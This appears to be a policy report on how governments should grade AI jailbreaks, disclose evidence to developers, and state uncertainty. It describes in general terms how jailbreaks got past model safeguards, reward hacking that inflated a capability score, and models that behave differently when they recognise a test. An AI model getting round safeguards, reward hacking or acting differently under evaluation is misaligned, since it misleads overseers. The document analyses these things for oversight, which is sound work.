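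### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A serious attack usually takes many steps, and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one of them. This is the main reason to treat a universal jailbreak as stronger grounds for action.

Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. As a safety margin, its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests within that margin, but none that the company considers harmful. Anthropic puts all the Fable jailbreaks reported by June 30 in this category. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, went further and said that the technique was one defenders use and not a jailbreak at all, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. That seems too generous, because the model answered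 requests that the safeguards were supposed to block, which makes it a jailbreak, though possibly a harmless one.

The official response did not closely follow this distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. GPT-5.5 was still available in June, when Anthropic used it as a comparison, though OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreak by then. Yet the government forced offline a different model with a jailbreak that its developer called narrow.

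A government should consider how much harm a jailbreak's output could do, as well as how broadly the jailbreak works. A narrow jailbreak that yields one unknown flaw in software used by every bank could do more damage than a universal one that yields textbook chemistry. For most narrow jailbreaks, asking the developer to repair the safeguard is enough. A government that wants the model taken offline should be able to identify the specific output that makes waiting for the repair too dangerous.

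### The jailbreak severity scale

After the June dispute Anthropic agreed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common way of grading jailbreaks. In early July it published a first version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only cybersecurity. The levels run from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions:

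- *Capability gain*: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- *Breadth*: how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- *Ease of weaponization*: how much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- *Discoverability*: how easily can an attacker learn the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The grader may raise that level, for example if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it.

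Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A severity grade therefore needs a date, since it depends on what existing tools can already find as well as on what the model does.

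By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak Amazon reported would score at or near zero for capability gain. An official who thought it exposed abilities unique to Mythos would have scored it near the top. Using the scale, the two sides would have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, but they would still have needed a fair comparison to settle it. The scale also uses a post-AI baseline, since existing tools include weaker AI models. As those models improve, equally powerful jailbreaks will get lower grades.

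Adding up the scores loses information too. A jailbreak that greatly helps experts but is known to only one trusted researcher could get the same total as a weak one that is widely available online, even though the first calls for a quiet repair and the second may need little more than routine maintenance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* makes this objection to single scores in general. The easy fix is to put all four scores in the notice along with the level.

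CNAS proposed a rival set of questions for the government's use. Three of them resemble Anthropic's, but the fourth, "depth", is whether a jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in a long conversation or a task that the model carries out on its own. That seems worth including, because much serious hacking takes a long time. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale modeled on the scores that security teams use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as grading capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, so the industry appears to be following Anthropic's general approach.

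### Skills that help defenders

Because defenders also use models to find flaws in software, restricting that skill has a cost in security as well as in money.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It aims to block some, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" work, such as developing exploits, although security professionals do this every day with their clients' permission. It allows many low-risk requests and tries not to interfere with ordinary work such as debugging. Whether a high-risk request is legitimate depends on who is asking and what they are authorized to do, which a filter reading the conversation usually can't verify. The natural remedy is to check users' identities and give approved defenders more access, which is roughly what Commerce did with its list of organizations for Mythos 5.

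The boundary between the groups also moves, because Anthropic's definition treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it and low-risk if they can. If a government alleges "advanced cyber capabilities" without listing tasks, the developer has to guess which group it means. *CyberDualEval* (2026) had human graders rate individual tasks on a four-step scale of weaponization and let them answer "Uncertain". A government could rate the tasks in its notice the same way.

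### Further training and open weights

Some models fail a dangerous-capability test and then pass it after a little more training. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, this matters if the developer sells further training as a service or if someone might steal the weights. The finding should state how much data, computing power and skill the extra training took. Testers can also give the same training to an older open-weight model. If that model passes too, most of the danger comes from the training, and restricting the new model would achieve little.

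With open weights, anyone who has the hardware can do the training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the baseline argument for open models that only match cheap existing tools, but adds that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm may come later. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter measures for those well below them. But the best closed models keep improving, so an open model "well below the frontier" at the end of 2026 may be more dangerous than any model that existed two years earlier.

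A claim that safeguards failed means little for an open-weight model, because users can run it without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing. The government's case therefore has to rest on its claim about the model's capabilities. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also notes that developers can't centrally patch open-weight models. After release, a notice can lead the developer to change its next model and the government to warn likely targets, but it can't bring back the copies already downloaded.

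### Who has to prove what

Some critics oppose the whole arrangement, arguing that it lets developers carry on until the government finds a danger and sends a notice. Leading researchers have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. Given those stakes and that disagreement, the critics think a developer should have to show that its work is safe before continuing. They add that government testers don't certify models as safe, so the absence of a notice is very little evidence that a model is safe.

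Defenders of testing reply that companies may generally sell a new product unless a law forbids it, and that documented dangers help persuade legislators to pass one. American drug makers did not have to prove that their products work until 1962, after decades of weaker laws and a public scandal. A strict demand for proof of safety would also amount to a ban on frontier models, because nobody knows how to prove that a model has no jailbreaks. Some critics would welcome a ban, so their disagreement with the defenders is about whether to build these systems at all.

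A milder, workable demand is for the developer to write a *safety case*, an argument from its test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough. Outsiders can then look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions, and the Frontier Model Forum describes reviews of this kind. The government would still need notices for cases in which the argument turned out to be wrong, just as drug regulators still write to manufacturers after approving their products.

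The burden of proof also shifted during the June dispute, because once the letter was in force, Anthropic had to convince the government that its repairs worked. This is reasonable if the government has already demonstrated a fault, since the developer knows its own safeguards best. But the government is better placed to compare the model with others, because CAISI can often test several developers' models with the safeguards reduced, whereas Anthropic could test its rivals' products only from the outside. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak themselves and try it on models from across the industry.

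## What evidence and reasons the developer is given

A government that finds a model dangerous has to decide how much of the supporting material to give the developer. It could send only the verdict, or everything, including the test itself. The more it sends, the more easily the developer can fix the model or show that the testers made a mistake. But some of the material is dangerous, and some loses its value once the developer has seen it.

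### Six levels of disclosure

Suppose government testers find that a model with its safeguards off can break into 12 of 40 practice servers, and that the public version gives some of the same help when jailbroken.

If the testers tell the developer only that the model is dangerous and its safeguards fail, the developer can take the model offline or tighten every filter, but it can't fix the specific fault or judge whether the testers are right.

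A developer given the *reasons* learns about the 12 servers, how many of them the best rival model got into, and what kind of request the jailbreak gets through. It can then dispute the inference, for instance by arguing that the rival is just as dangerous, and it knows which of its teams should work on the problem. The US aviation regulator disclosed less than this in its 2018 directive on the Boeing 737 MAX. It told pilots how to respond to a fault without naming the system that caused it.

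The *test method* covers the version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts and the scoring. A developer can use it to spot a weak or unfair test. The budget of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) can make a large difference by itself. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK institute in which models attacked simulated networks. Performance rose by up to 59% when the budget went from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it was still rising at 100 million. The developer can also build a similar test, but if its result differs, it won't know whether the government made a mistake or used servers that were easier to attack.

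A *reproducible demonstration* contains the exact prompts, settings and programs the developer needs to get the same result. Engineers can then find which filter failed, change it and check that the change works. For a jailbreak, the prompts alone may not be enough. When the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, its testers used a custom program that kept inserting the same bypass from one exchange to the next, even after the model had blocked a request. An engineer who received only the wording of the bypass might have tried it once, seen it fail and concluded that the finding was wrong. A demonstration also covers only one case, so proof that the model can break into one server doesn't establish that it can break into twelve.

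*Full transcripts* record everything the model wrote and did in every attempt, including the failures, so the developer can check whether the successes were real, which it can't do from the score alone. METR, for example, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. OpenAI reports that METR's first result for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from *reward hacking*, in which a model uses a shortcut to get credit without doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours.

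Finally, the government can hand over the *test items*, in this case the 40 servers and the scoring rules. The developer can then rerun the whole test on every new version of the model and look for broken tasks, such as a server with a missing file. It can also train the model on the test items, after which the test is of little use.

A government doesn't have to go through these levels in order. By the evening of June 12, Anthropic had seen a demonstration of a jailbreak but had no written reasons from the government.

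### Why developers need the details

The argument for generous disclosure has three premises:

1. A developer can't repair a fault that it can't reproduce.
2. A developer can't challenge a finding without knowing the reasons for it.
3. A government that wants a product repaired or withdrawn should make both the repair and the challenge possible.

If all three are true, the government should hand over its reasons and enough evidence to reproduce the fault.

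The first premise is strong for jailbreaks. Anthropic based its June repair on Amazon's report, which it reviewed with Amazon and the government. Without the report, Anthropic could only have made its filters stricter across the board. That would have blocked more legitimate work, and Anthropic could not have checked whether the jailbreak still got through. The premise is weaker for findings about capability. Developers usually respond to these by adding safeguards. For that, they mainly need to know what kind of task the model performed, and they can build their own practice servers.

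The second premise is true, but reasons help a developer dispute only what the government infers from its results. A mistake in the results themselves may be visible only in the transcripts. When the government gives no reasons, it is also hard to tell whether a developer is stubborn or confused. Lawrence reports that a source familiar with the June calls told Fox Business that Anthropic brushed off the government's initial concerns. A source close to the company said that it received no details and never refused to fix anything. If officials had sent even one page describing the jailbreak and the repair they wanted, outsiders could now check whether Anthropic refused to make that repair.

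Some officials would reject the third premise in an emergency. If criminals are using a jailbreak to attack hospitals, the government shouldn't wait to compile its evidence before issuing an order. That justifies sending the evidence a day or two after the order, but not withholding it permanently. When a notice is only advisory, the government also has a practical reason to share good evidence, which is its best means of persuading the developer.

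None of this requires the government to hand over every test item. That would take a further argument, that partial evidence is misleading because the government chooses which parts to share. This is a real risk, since officials could describe the 12 successful break-ins in detail and leave out that the testers had given the model hints. But a trusted outsider could check for such omissions without giving the developer the servers.

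### When secrecy is justified

Secrecy is easiest to justify for test items. OpenAI warns of *contamination*, in which a model does well because it has already seen the tasks or their answers. A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, so the greater worry is that it will train the model to fail or refuse on these 40 servers while leaving it just as able to attack others. Similarly, a developer can block the exact prompts in a jailbreak report but miss close variants. Testers can guard against this by withholding some variants until the retest.

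The same concern applies to full transcripts, because a developer could reconstruct most of the tasks from them. It hardly applies to the reasons or the general method. If the model runs on the developer's servers during the test, however, the developer may be able to read the tasks anyway. Anthropic, for instance, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. A government that wants to keep its tasks secret has to run the model on its own computers or trust the developer not to look.

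The need to protect intelligence sources mostly affects the evidence for claims that harm is likely. If the government has intercepted a message in which a foreign spy agency discusses using a certain model, quoting the message to the developer could reveal the interception. The June letter named a risk of this sort, diversion to foreign military intelligence, and Commerce may have had evidence that it couldn't show to Anthropic. But a report of how Anthropic's own model responded to government testers' prompts would rarely expose a source.

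The NSA's benchmark is harder to judge, because its tasks might reveal which attack methods the agency knows or uses. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the definition of "advanced cyber capabilities" to emerge from the classified process, which would limit developers' ability to challenge a designation. The NSA could avoid part of this problem by publishing the definition and keeping the tasks secret.

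The last worry is that a working demonstration, if it leaks, gives attackers instructions. The main danger is that someone steals the notice from an inbox, not that the developer misuses it, since the developer already has the model and can switch off the safeguards. How much this matters depends on how long the information stays harmful. A jailbreak is much less useful to attackers once the developer has blocked it, so the government should send it quickly and in full, over a secure channel. Instructions for making a virus more contagious stay dangerous for decades, so the testers can send only the prompts and leave out the model's answer, which the developer can generate if it needs to.

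### Ways to share part of the evidence

When a government can't share everything, one compromise is to show classified evidence to employees of the developer who hold security clearances. This helps the developer decide whether to believe the government, because a cleared executive can read the evidence. It's much less useful for fixing the model, because the executive can't pass the details on to uncleared engineers. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who usually can't get an American clearance, and a small or foreign developer may have no cleared staff.

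An unclassified summary reaches everyone who needs it and costs little, but the government writes it and can leave out whatever helps the developer. One test of a summary is whether an engineer could use it to describe a result that would prove the finding wrong. "The model found exploitable flaws in 9 of 20 current web servers, without hints" passes this test, unlike "The model poses an unacceptable risk."

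When a benchmark must stay secret, sharing a few sample questions is a good compromise. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for at least one example question with an answer, plus a statement of how typical it is. The example they provide is about modifying a pathogen. They hide the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but give the approximate length of each missing passage, and they rate the question at the 54th percentile of difficulty. Readers can see what kind of knowledge the test requires without learning it. A developer could use the sample to write similar questions, but it couldn't find mistakes in the questions it hasn't seen.

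In a supervised rerun, the government repeats the secret test while the developer's engineers watch, or runs it on a repaired model and reports the new result. This is probably the best way to settle an argument about whether a result is real. CAISI did something similar in June when it tested the old and new safeguards on Fable. But reruns leak information about the test. A developer that gets a score for every task after every small change can slowly tune its model to the test without seeing a question, so the government should limit the number of reruns or report only the total score.

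Someone independent could also check the evidence on the developer's behalf. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this for public reports: a company leaves out hazardous details, shows them to a third party such as a government AI institute, and publishes the third party's statement. When the government makes the accusation, a different body has to check the evidence. The research centers proposed by the Federation of American Scientists already have secure facilities, and their contracts keep them from depending on money from AI developers. They are less clearly independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them. A developer might reasonably ask for a say in choosing the assessor.

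The government should list what it has held back and why, whichever compromise it picks. A developer that knows transcripts have been withheld, for example, can ask to see a few of them under supervision.

### What American law requires

The leading American case on secret evidence began in 2012, when Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama prohibited the deal. Ralls had sent CFIUS written arguments, met its officials and answered their questions.

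In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that this was not enough. Ralls had never seen the evidence, so it had no chance to "tailor its submission" to the government's concerns. Before the government takes someone's property, the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires it to at least tell the owner about the action, show the owner the unclassified evidence behind it, and allow a reply. National security justified withholding only the classified evidence. The court required these steps even though it was unsure whether a reply from Ralls would have changed the president's decision.

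A lower court then ordered CFIUS to hand over its unclassified information and factual findings, consider a written rebuttal and send the president an updated recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that CFIUS produced 3,487 pages in November 2014. The page count is a poor measure of how useful the pages were, but it shows that the government had a good deal it could disclose, though it had earlier shown Ralls none of its evidence.

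It is unclear how much *Ralls* would help an AI developer. An advisory notice takes no property, so the decision doesn't help a developer that receives one. After the binding notice of June 12, Anthropic could have argued that it had lost the benefit of its customer contracts, which courts treat as property. The government could have replied that nobody has a right to export and that the notice still allowed sales to Americans. It could also have argued that the matter was urgent, since courts sometimes let officials act first and hear objections afterward. The controls ended after 18 days, apparently before any court had considered the question.

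Most federal agencies must also follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Before an agency withdraws a license, it must normally give the holder written notice of "the facts or conduct which may warrant the action" and a chance to comply, according to the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*. An agency that turns down a written application must generally give brief grounds. If the law entitles someone to a formal hearing, the agency must state its legal authority and the facts and law at issue.

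The exceptions could cover many AI cases. An agency may skip the warning about a license when public health or safety requires it. The hearing rules in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code exclude military and foreign affairs, as well as decisions that rest solely on "inspections, tests, or elections". The exclusion for tests seems unlikely to cover a decision to restrict a model, because that decision usually depends on judgments about the baseline and the likely attackers as well as on a capability evaluation. A government lawyer might still invoke the exclusion by arguing that the evaluation is a test.

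For export controls, Congress went further. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything the Commerce Department does in this area from these duties and from the act's rules on judicial review. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a company that runs a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region asked the D.C. Circuit to remove it from Commerce's list of foreign parties that generally can't receive American exports. The court said it could step in only if the department had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and that an ordinary legal or factual error wasn't enough. It quoted an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The court would probably have applied the same standard to Legion LegalTech's argument that the June directive exceeded the department's authority.

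A constitutional claim might have a better chance. The judges in *Ralls* examined the procedure even though a statute barred them from reviewing the president's decision. The export exemption also lists sections of the Administrative Procedure Act without mentioning the Constitution.

A fair argument for the exemption is that Commerce may need to stop a shipment before a foreign buyer finds out, and a hearing would defeat that purpose. But the need for speed doesn't justify keeping the facts from an American company once the order is in force. Moloney (2025) argues that the officials who run the list of restricted foreign parties should give each listed party a factual justification and cite the statutory provisions behind it. The June letter cited its legal grounds, so by that standard it lacked only the facts.

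### What European law requires

European law gives developers more rights. Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives developers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of an earlier regulation on product checks. An authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, send it to the company without delay and explain how to appeal. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to be heard before it acts. In an urgent case it can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

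The EU's treaties require legal acts to include reasons, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people access to their own file, subject to confidentiality. Developers are also entitled to reasons earlier, when the European Commission requests access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The Commission must explain the purpose of the request, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

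Under these rules, an official could still have sent an urgent letter on the afternoon of June 12, but it would have had to specify the problem. The rules don't settle how much of the evidence a developer can see. "Exact grounds" would presumably include the finding that a jailbreak produced working exploits, but perhaps not the prompts. It is also unclear whether secret test tasks would count as confidential material that the Commission could keep out of the file.

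### What three reporting standards ask for

Officials can improve a notice by borrowing from published lists of what an evaluation report should contain. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides one, drawn from 25 earlier papers. The list covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer or government chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should explain their choices, assumptions and limitations throughout.

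Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 existing reports from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each point, and the average was 0.86. Scores were lowest for the selection and payment of auditors (0.15) and for access and resources (0.35). Two government reports, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, scored higher than most but gave only minimal information about access. A developer would find it hard to answer a notice with that gap, since government testers often have access that real attackers lack.

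The STREAM standard has 28 criteria, revised after feedback from 23 experts. It emphasizes what a score means, so testers should state which results would count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks a capability, and whether they decided this before running the test. In one example, a score below 60% on a laboratory quiz is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it has that skill. The criteria apply to the report, not the test, so a report of a badly designed test can still get full marks.

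Of the three, OpenAI's playbook is the most useful on AI agents. It asks for the claim, the content of the test, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for false results. OpenAI is likely to receive notices itself, and each requirement gives a developer another possible reason to reject a finding. But much of the playbook's advice would make findings of danger more likely, because it tells testers to use stronger tools and larger budgets.

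All three lists are for reports that may have many readers, so a notice to one developer can leave some items out. The testers' professional backgrounds, for example, seldom affect a repair. The most useful items for a notice are these:

| What to include | What the developer can do with it | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| The capability and the type of attacker | Work out what evidence would answer the claim | McCaslin and colleagues |
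| The model version and the active safeguards | Test the same system | OpenAI |
| The testers' access, tools and budget | Judge whether a real attacker could do the same | OpenAI |
| A sample task and answer, and how typical they are | Judge the difficulty and build similar tests | McCaslin and colleagues |
| The score that would show danger, and when testers set it | Check that nobody fitted the standard to the result | McCaslin and colleagues |
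| Results for people or other models | Estimate the added danger | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Checks for reward hacking and broken tasks | See how many of the successes were real | OpenAI |
| Disagreements about what the results mean | Find the weakest part of the case | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Changes that would make the finding out of date | Know when to ask for a new test | Staufer and colleagues |
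| A contact for corrections | Report a mistake before acting on it | Staufer and colleagues |

Most of this should fit on two or three pages, and testers who have done their work properly will already have the information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that developers often give government institutes similar details about their own tests. It seems fair for the institutes to do the same.

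A notice about a jailbreak also needs the exact steps to reproduce it, which none of the lists requires. Leaving them out makes sense in a public report, where they would help attackers. A private notice should put the steps in a separate attachment, so that executives and lawyers can share the main document without circulating the jailbreak.

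## How to state uncertainty

A developer with a full description of a test still has to decide how far to trust the result. Suppose government testers try one jailbreak 40 times on the public version of a model, and the model writes a working exploit 6 times. Another 40 attempts might give a different count. Better testers might have succeeded more often. The model might have detected the test and acted differently, and the exploit might be of little use to a real criminal.

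If a notice sums all this up as "moderate confidence", the developer can't tell which doubt the testers have in mind. Testers can reduce *sampling error*, the luck in a limited number of attempts, by making more attempts. More attempts don't help if the testers had poor tools, if the model behaved better during testing than it otherwise would, or if the test has little to do with real attacks. NIST has complained that AI evaluators often fail to state precisely what they have measured.

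### Six successes in 40 attempts

Six successes in 40 attempts is a rate of 15%, but the jailbreak's true success rate could well be 10% or 25%. An exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 30%. The 95% means that if many teams ran such tests and calculated intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

A common shortcut is to add and subtract about two standard errors, which here gives 4% to 26%. In simulations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals are unreliable when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. The shortcut is at its worst when every attempt fails, because it then gives an interval of zero width, as if the testers had proved that the jailbreak never works. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals did best on pass/fail data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*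 (2026). For 6 out of 40, the Wilson interval is 7% to 29%, so the choice among sound methods hardly matters.

An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 15% chance of success, has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Uncertainty about the 15% makes the 80% uncertain too. It would be 46% if the true rate were 6%, and 97% if the true rate were 30%.

But attempts often aren't independent. Suppose the jailbreak always works on 15% of programs and never on the rest. An attacker who wants to break into one particular program then has a 15% chance, no matter how many times they try. An attacker who would accept any program can try ten different ones and still has an 80% chance of breaking into at least one.

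The interval is also too narrow if the results are not independent. If the testers made five tries at each of eight programs, and tries at the same program tend to come out alike, the 40 results may contain little more information than 8 would. *evalci* (2026) cites a calculation in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. If they were three times as large here, the 40 tries would give less information than five independent ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends models that estimate the difficulty of each task and separate the sources of variation. A simpler option is to list the results for each program in the notice.

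A test with no successes needs an interval too. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, all 60 attempts will fail in about one of every 20 tests of that size. So a team with no success in 60 attempts can't exclude a rate near 5%. As a rule of thumb, *n* failures in a row are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 divided by *n*, so it takes about 300 failures to exclude a rate of 1%. Even a 1% rate may be too high if attackers can automate thousands of attempts.

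### A test shows at least what a model can do

Sampling error describes uncertainty only for the test as it was run. More elicitation might have raised the score, so a model's failure is weaker evidence that it lacks a capability than a success is that it has one.

An example is The Last Ones, a simulated network that AISI, the UK institute, estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. If they had stopped at 10 million, they could have run the test hundreds of times and calculated a very narrow interval around a success rate of zero. A fixed token limit also distorts results predictably, because models reach it first on the longest tasks, which are often the ones that matter most for serious attacks.

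A test can also be too easy. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in one of AISI's collections, which would take a person up to 12 hours. AISI therefore gave both models very wide upper error bars, because the collection had no harder tasks to show where they would start to fail.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers match the elicitation effort of a motivated bad actor, but says that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort is an open question. The proposal gives testers a target, but also implies that they can overshoot it. A result that took six specialists and a month of computing time is weak evidence about what a casual user could do. Besides the methods and budget, the notice should therefore state whether the score was still rising when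 the testers stopped.

### Whether the model behaves differently in a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Berglund and colleagues (2025), in which frontier models sorted transcripts into tests and real conversations with accuracy well above chance. It is less clear how much this changes their behavior.

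Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being in a test, and the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. The two results may be compatible, because the experiments used different models and measured different behavior. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found effects that differed between models in direction as well as size, so a developer can't assume that its model behaves worse in real life than in the test.

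Checking a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests takes little effort, but it may miss a lot. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model that has learned about evaluations in training may act more safely without mentioning them. Testers can learn more with access to the model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Government testers could do this only if the developer gave them that access.

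The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge how well a model's behavior fit its developer's intentions (an alignment assessment) because the model appeared to recognize the test. That was sensible for a question about how a model will behave, but it would make less sense for a finding about what a model can do, since a model that wrote a working exploit can write one whether or not it recognized the test.

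If a model suspects it is being tested, the results could make its safeguards look stronger or weaker than they are. The model may refuse more often than it would with a real user. It may also help readily because the target looks like a practice server, even though it would refuse to attack a real hospital. The notice should report any signs that the model recognized the test and whether they appeared alongside refusals or successes.

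### From the test to real harm

Even a perfect test of a model cannot show whether the model would help someone do damage. The best evidence comes from trials with people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned novices to work in a physical laboratory with or without AI models. The main outcome was whether they completed a sequence of tasks modeled on a technique called reverse genetics. Access to AI did not improve completion, but novices with AI got further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because hands-on techniques are easier to learn by watching.

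This trial's result is a good reason not to treat a high score on a biology quiz as proof of danger, but it is weak evidence of safety. So few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable.

Studies done on a computer are easier to run than laboratory studies, but they don't test laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answer written questions over two months, and 47 people with some programming experience do longer coding tasks. A study like this can measure whether AI helps a novice answer questions about viruses, but not whether the novice could grow one. It also has a sampling problem, because even hundreds of answers from ten people are evidence about only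 those ten.

In cybersecurity, the gap between test results and real attacks is often smaller, since an exploit that works on a copy of a real program will probably work on the original. The gap can still be large if nobody was watching the practice network for intruders. Aviation regulators can forecast crashes across a whole fleet because they have long records of how parts fail, but nobody has such records for attacks with AI.

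The chance that a verdict of "dangerous" is correct also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a benchmark flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, about a third, would be dangerous.

If 30% of the models were dangerous, the warnings would be right 79% of the time. A government that tests only the most powerful models may be closer to that case, though nobody knows the true share. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flagged the model, the chance that the warning is right would rise from a third to about 81%. Repeating the same test wouldn't help as much, because a safe model that was wrongly flagged once would probably be wrongly flagged again. This problem mostly affects verdicts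 based on a score. If the developer's engineers can run an exploit themselves, a false alarm about what the model can do is unlikely.

### Words, numbers and trust

Officials often prefer words such as "likely" to numbers, because a number can suggest more precision than they have. But readers don't agree on what the words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarizes climate science, gives each such phrase an official meaning. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a study in which 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open a table of official meanings, and others saw a numerical range beside each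 phrase.

A quarter of the readers took "very likely", which officially means over 90%, to mean less than 70%. Readers without numbers in the text gave the same median estimate, 33%, for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Putting the numbers in the text helped modestly, cutting the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Some of the remaining errors may come from confusing sentences. To balance the phrases, the researchers had reworded a few sentences awkwardly, such as one stating that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, later found a similar tendency in 24 countries for estimates to fall too close to 50%.

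Numbers helped more in a larger experiment with sentences from American intelligence reports. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, had 924 people, about half of them Australian, give a lowest, best and highest estimate for each phrase. The researchers then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one:

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
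|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Words with numbers on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Words with numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap scores are harsh, since a reader who answered 10% to 15% for "very unlikely" would score only 33%, even though the official range is 5% to 20%. But the brackets did best on both measures. The table did badly mainly because fewer than half of the people who could open it ever did. A notice that defines its terms in an appendix will probably have the same problem. Negative phrases such as "unlikely" also produced more disagreement than positive ones, so "an 80% chance that the attack fails" may be safer wording than "the attack is unlikely to succeed".

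Officials may worry that admitting uncertainty will make a developer dismiss the finding. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, on whether stating uncertainty lowers trust. In one, some people read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. Across the experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and the range lowered it by 0.15. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. In a field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range didn't measurably reduce trust.

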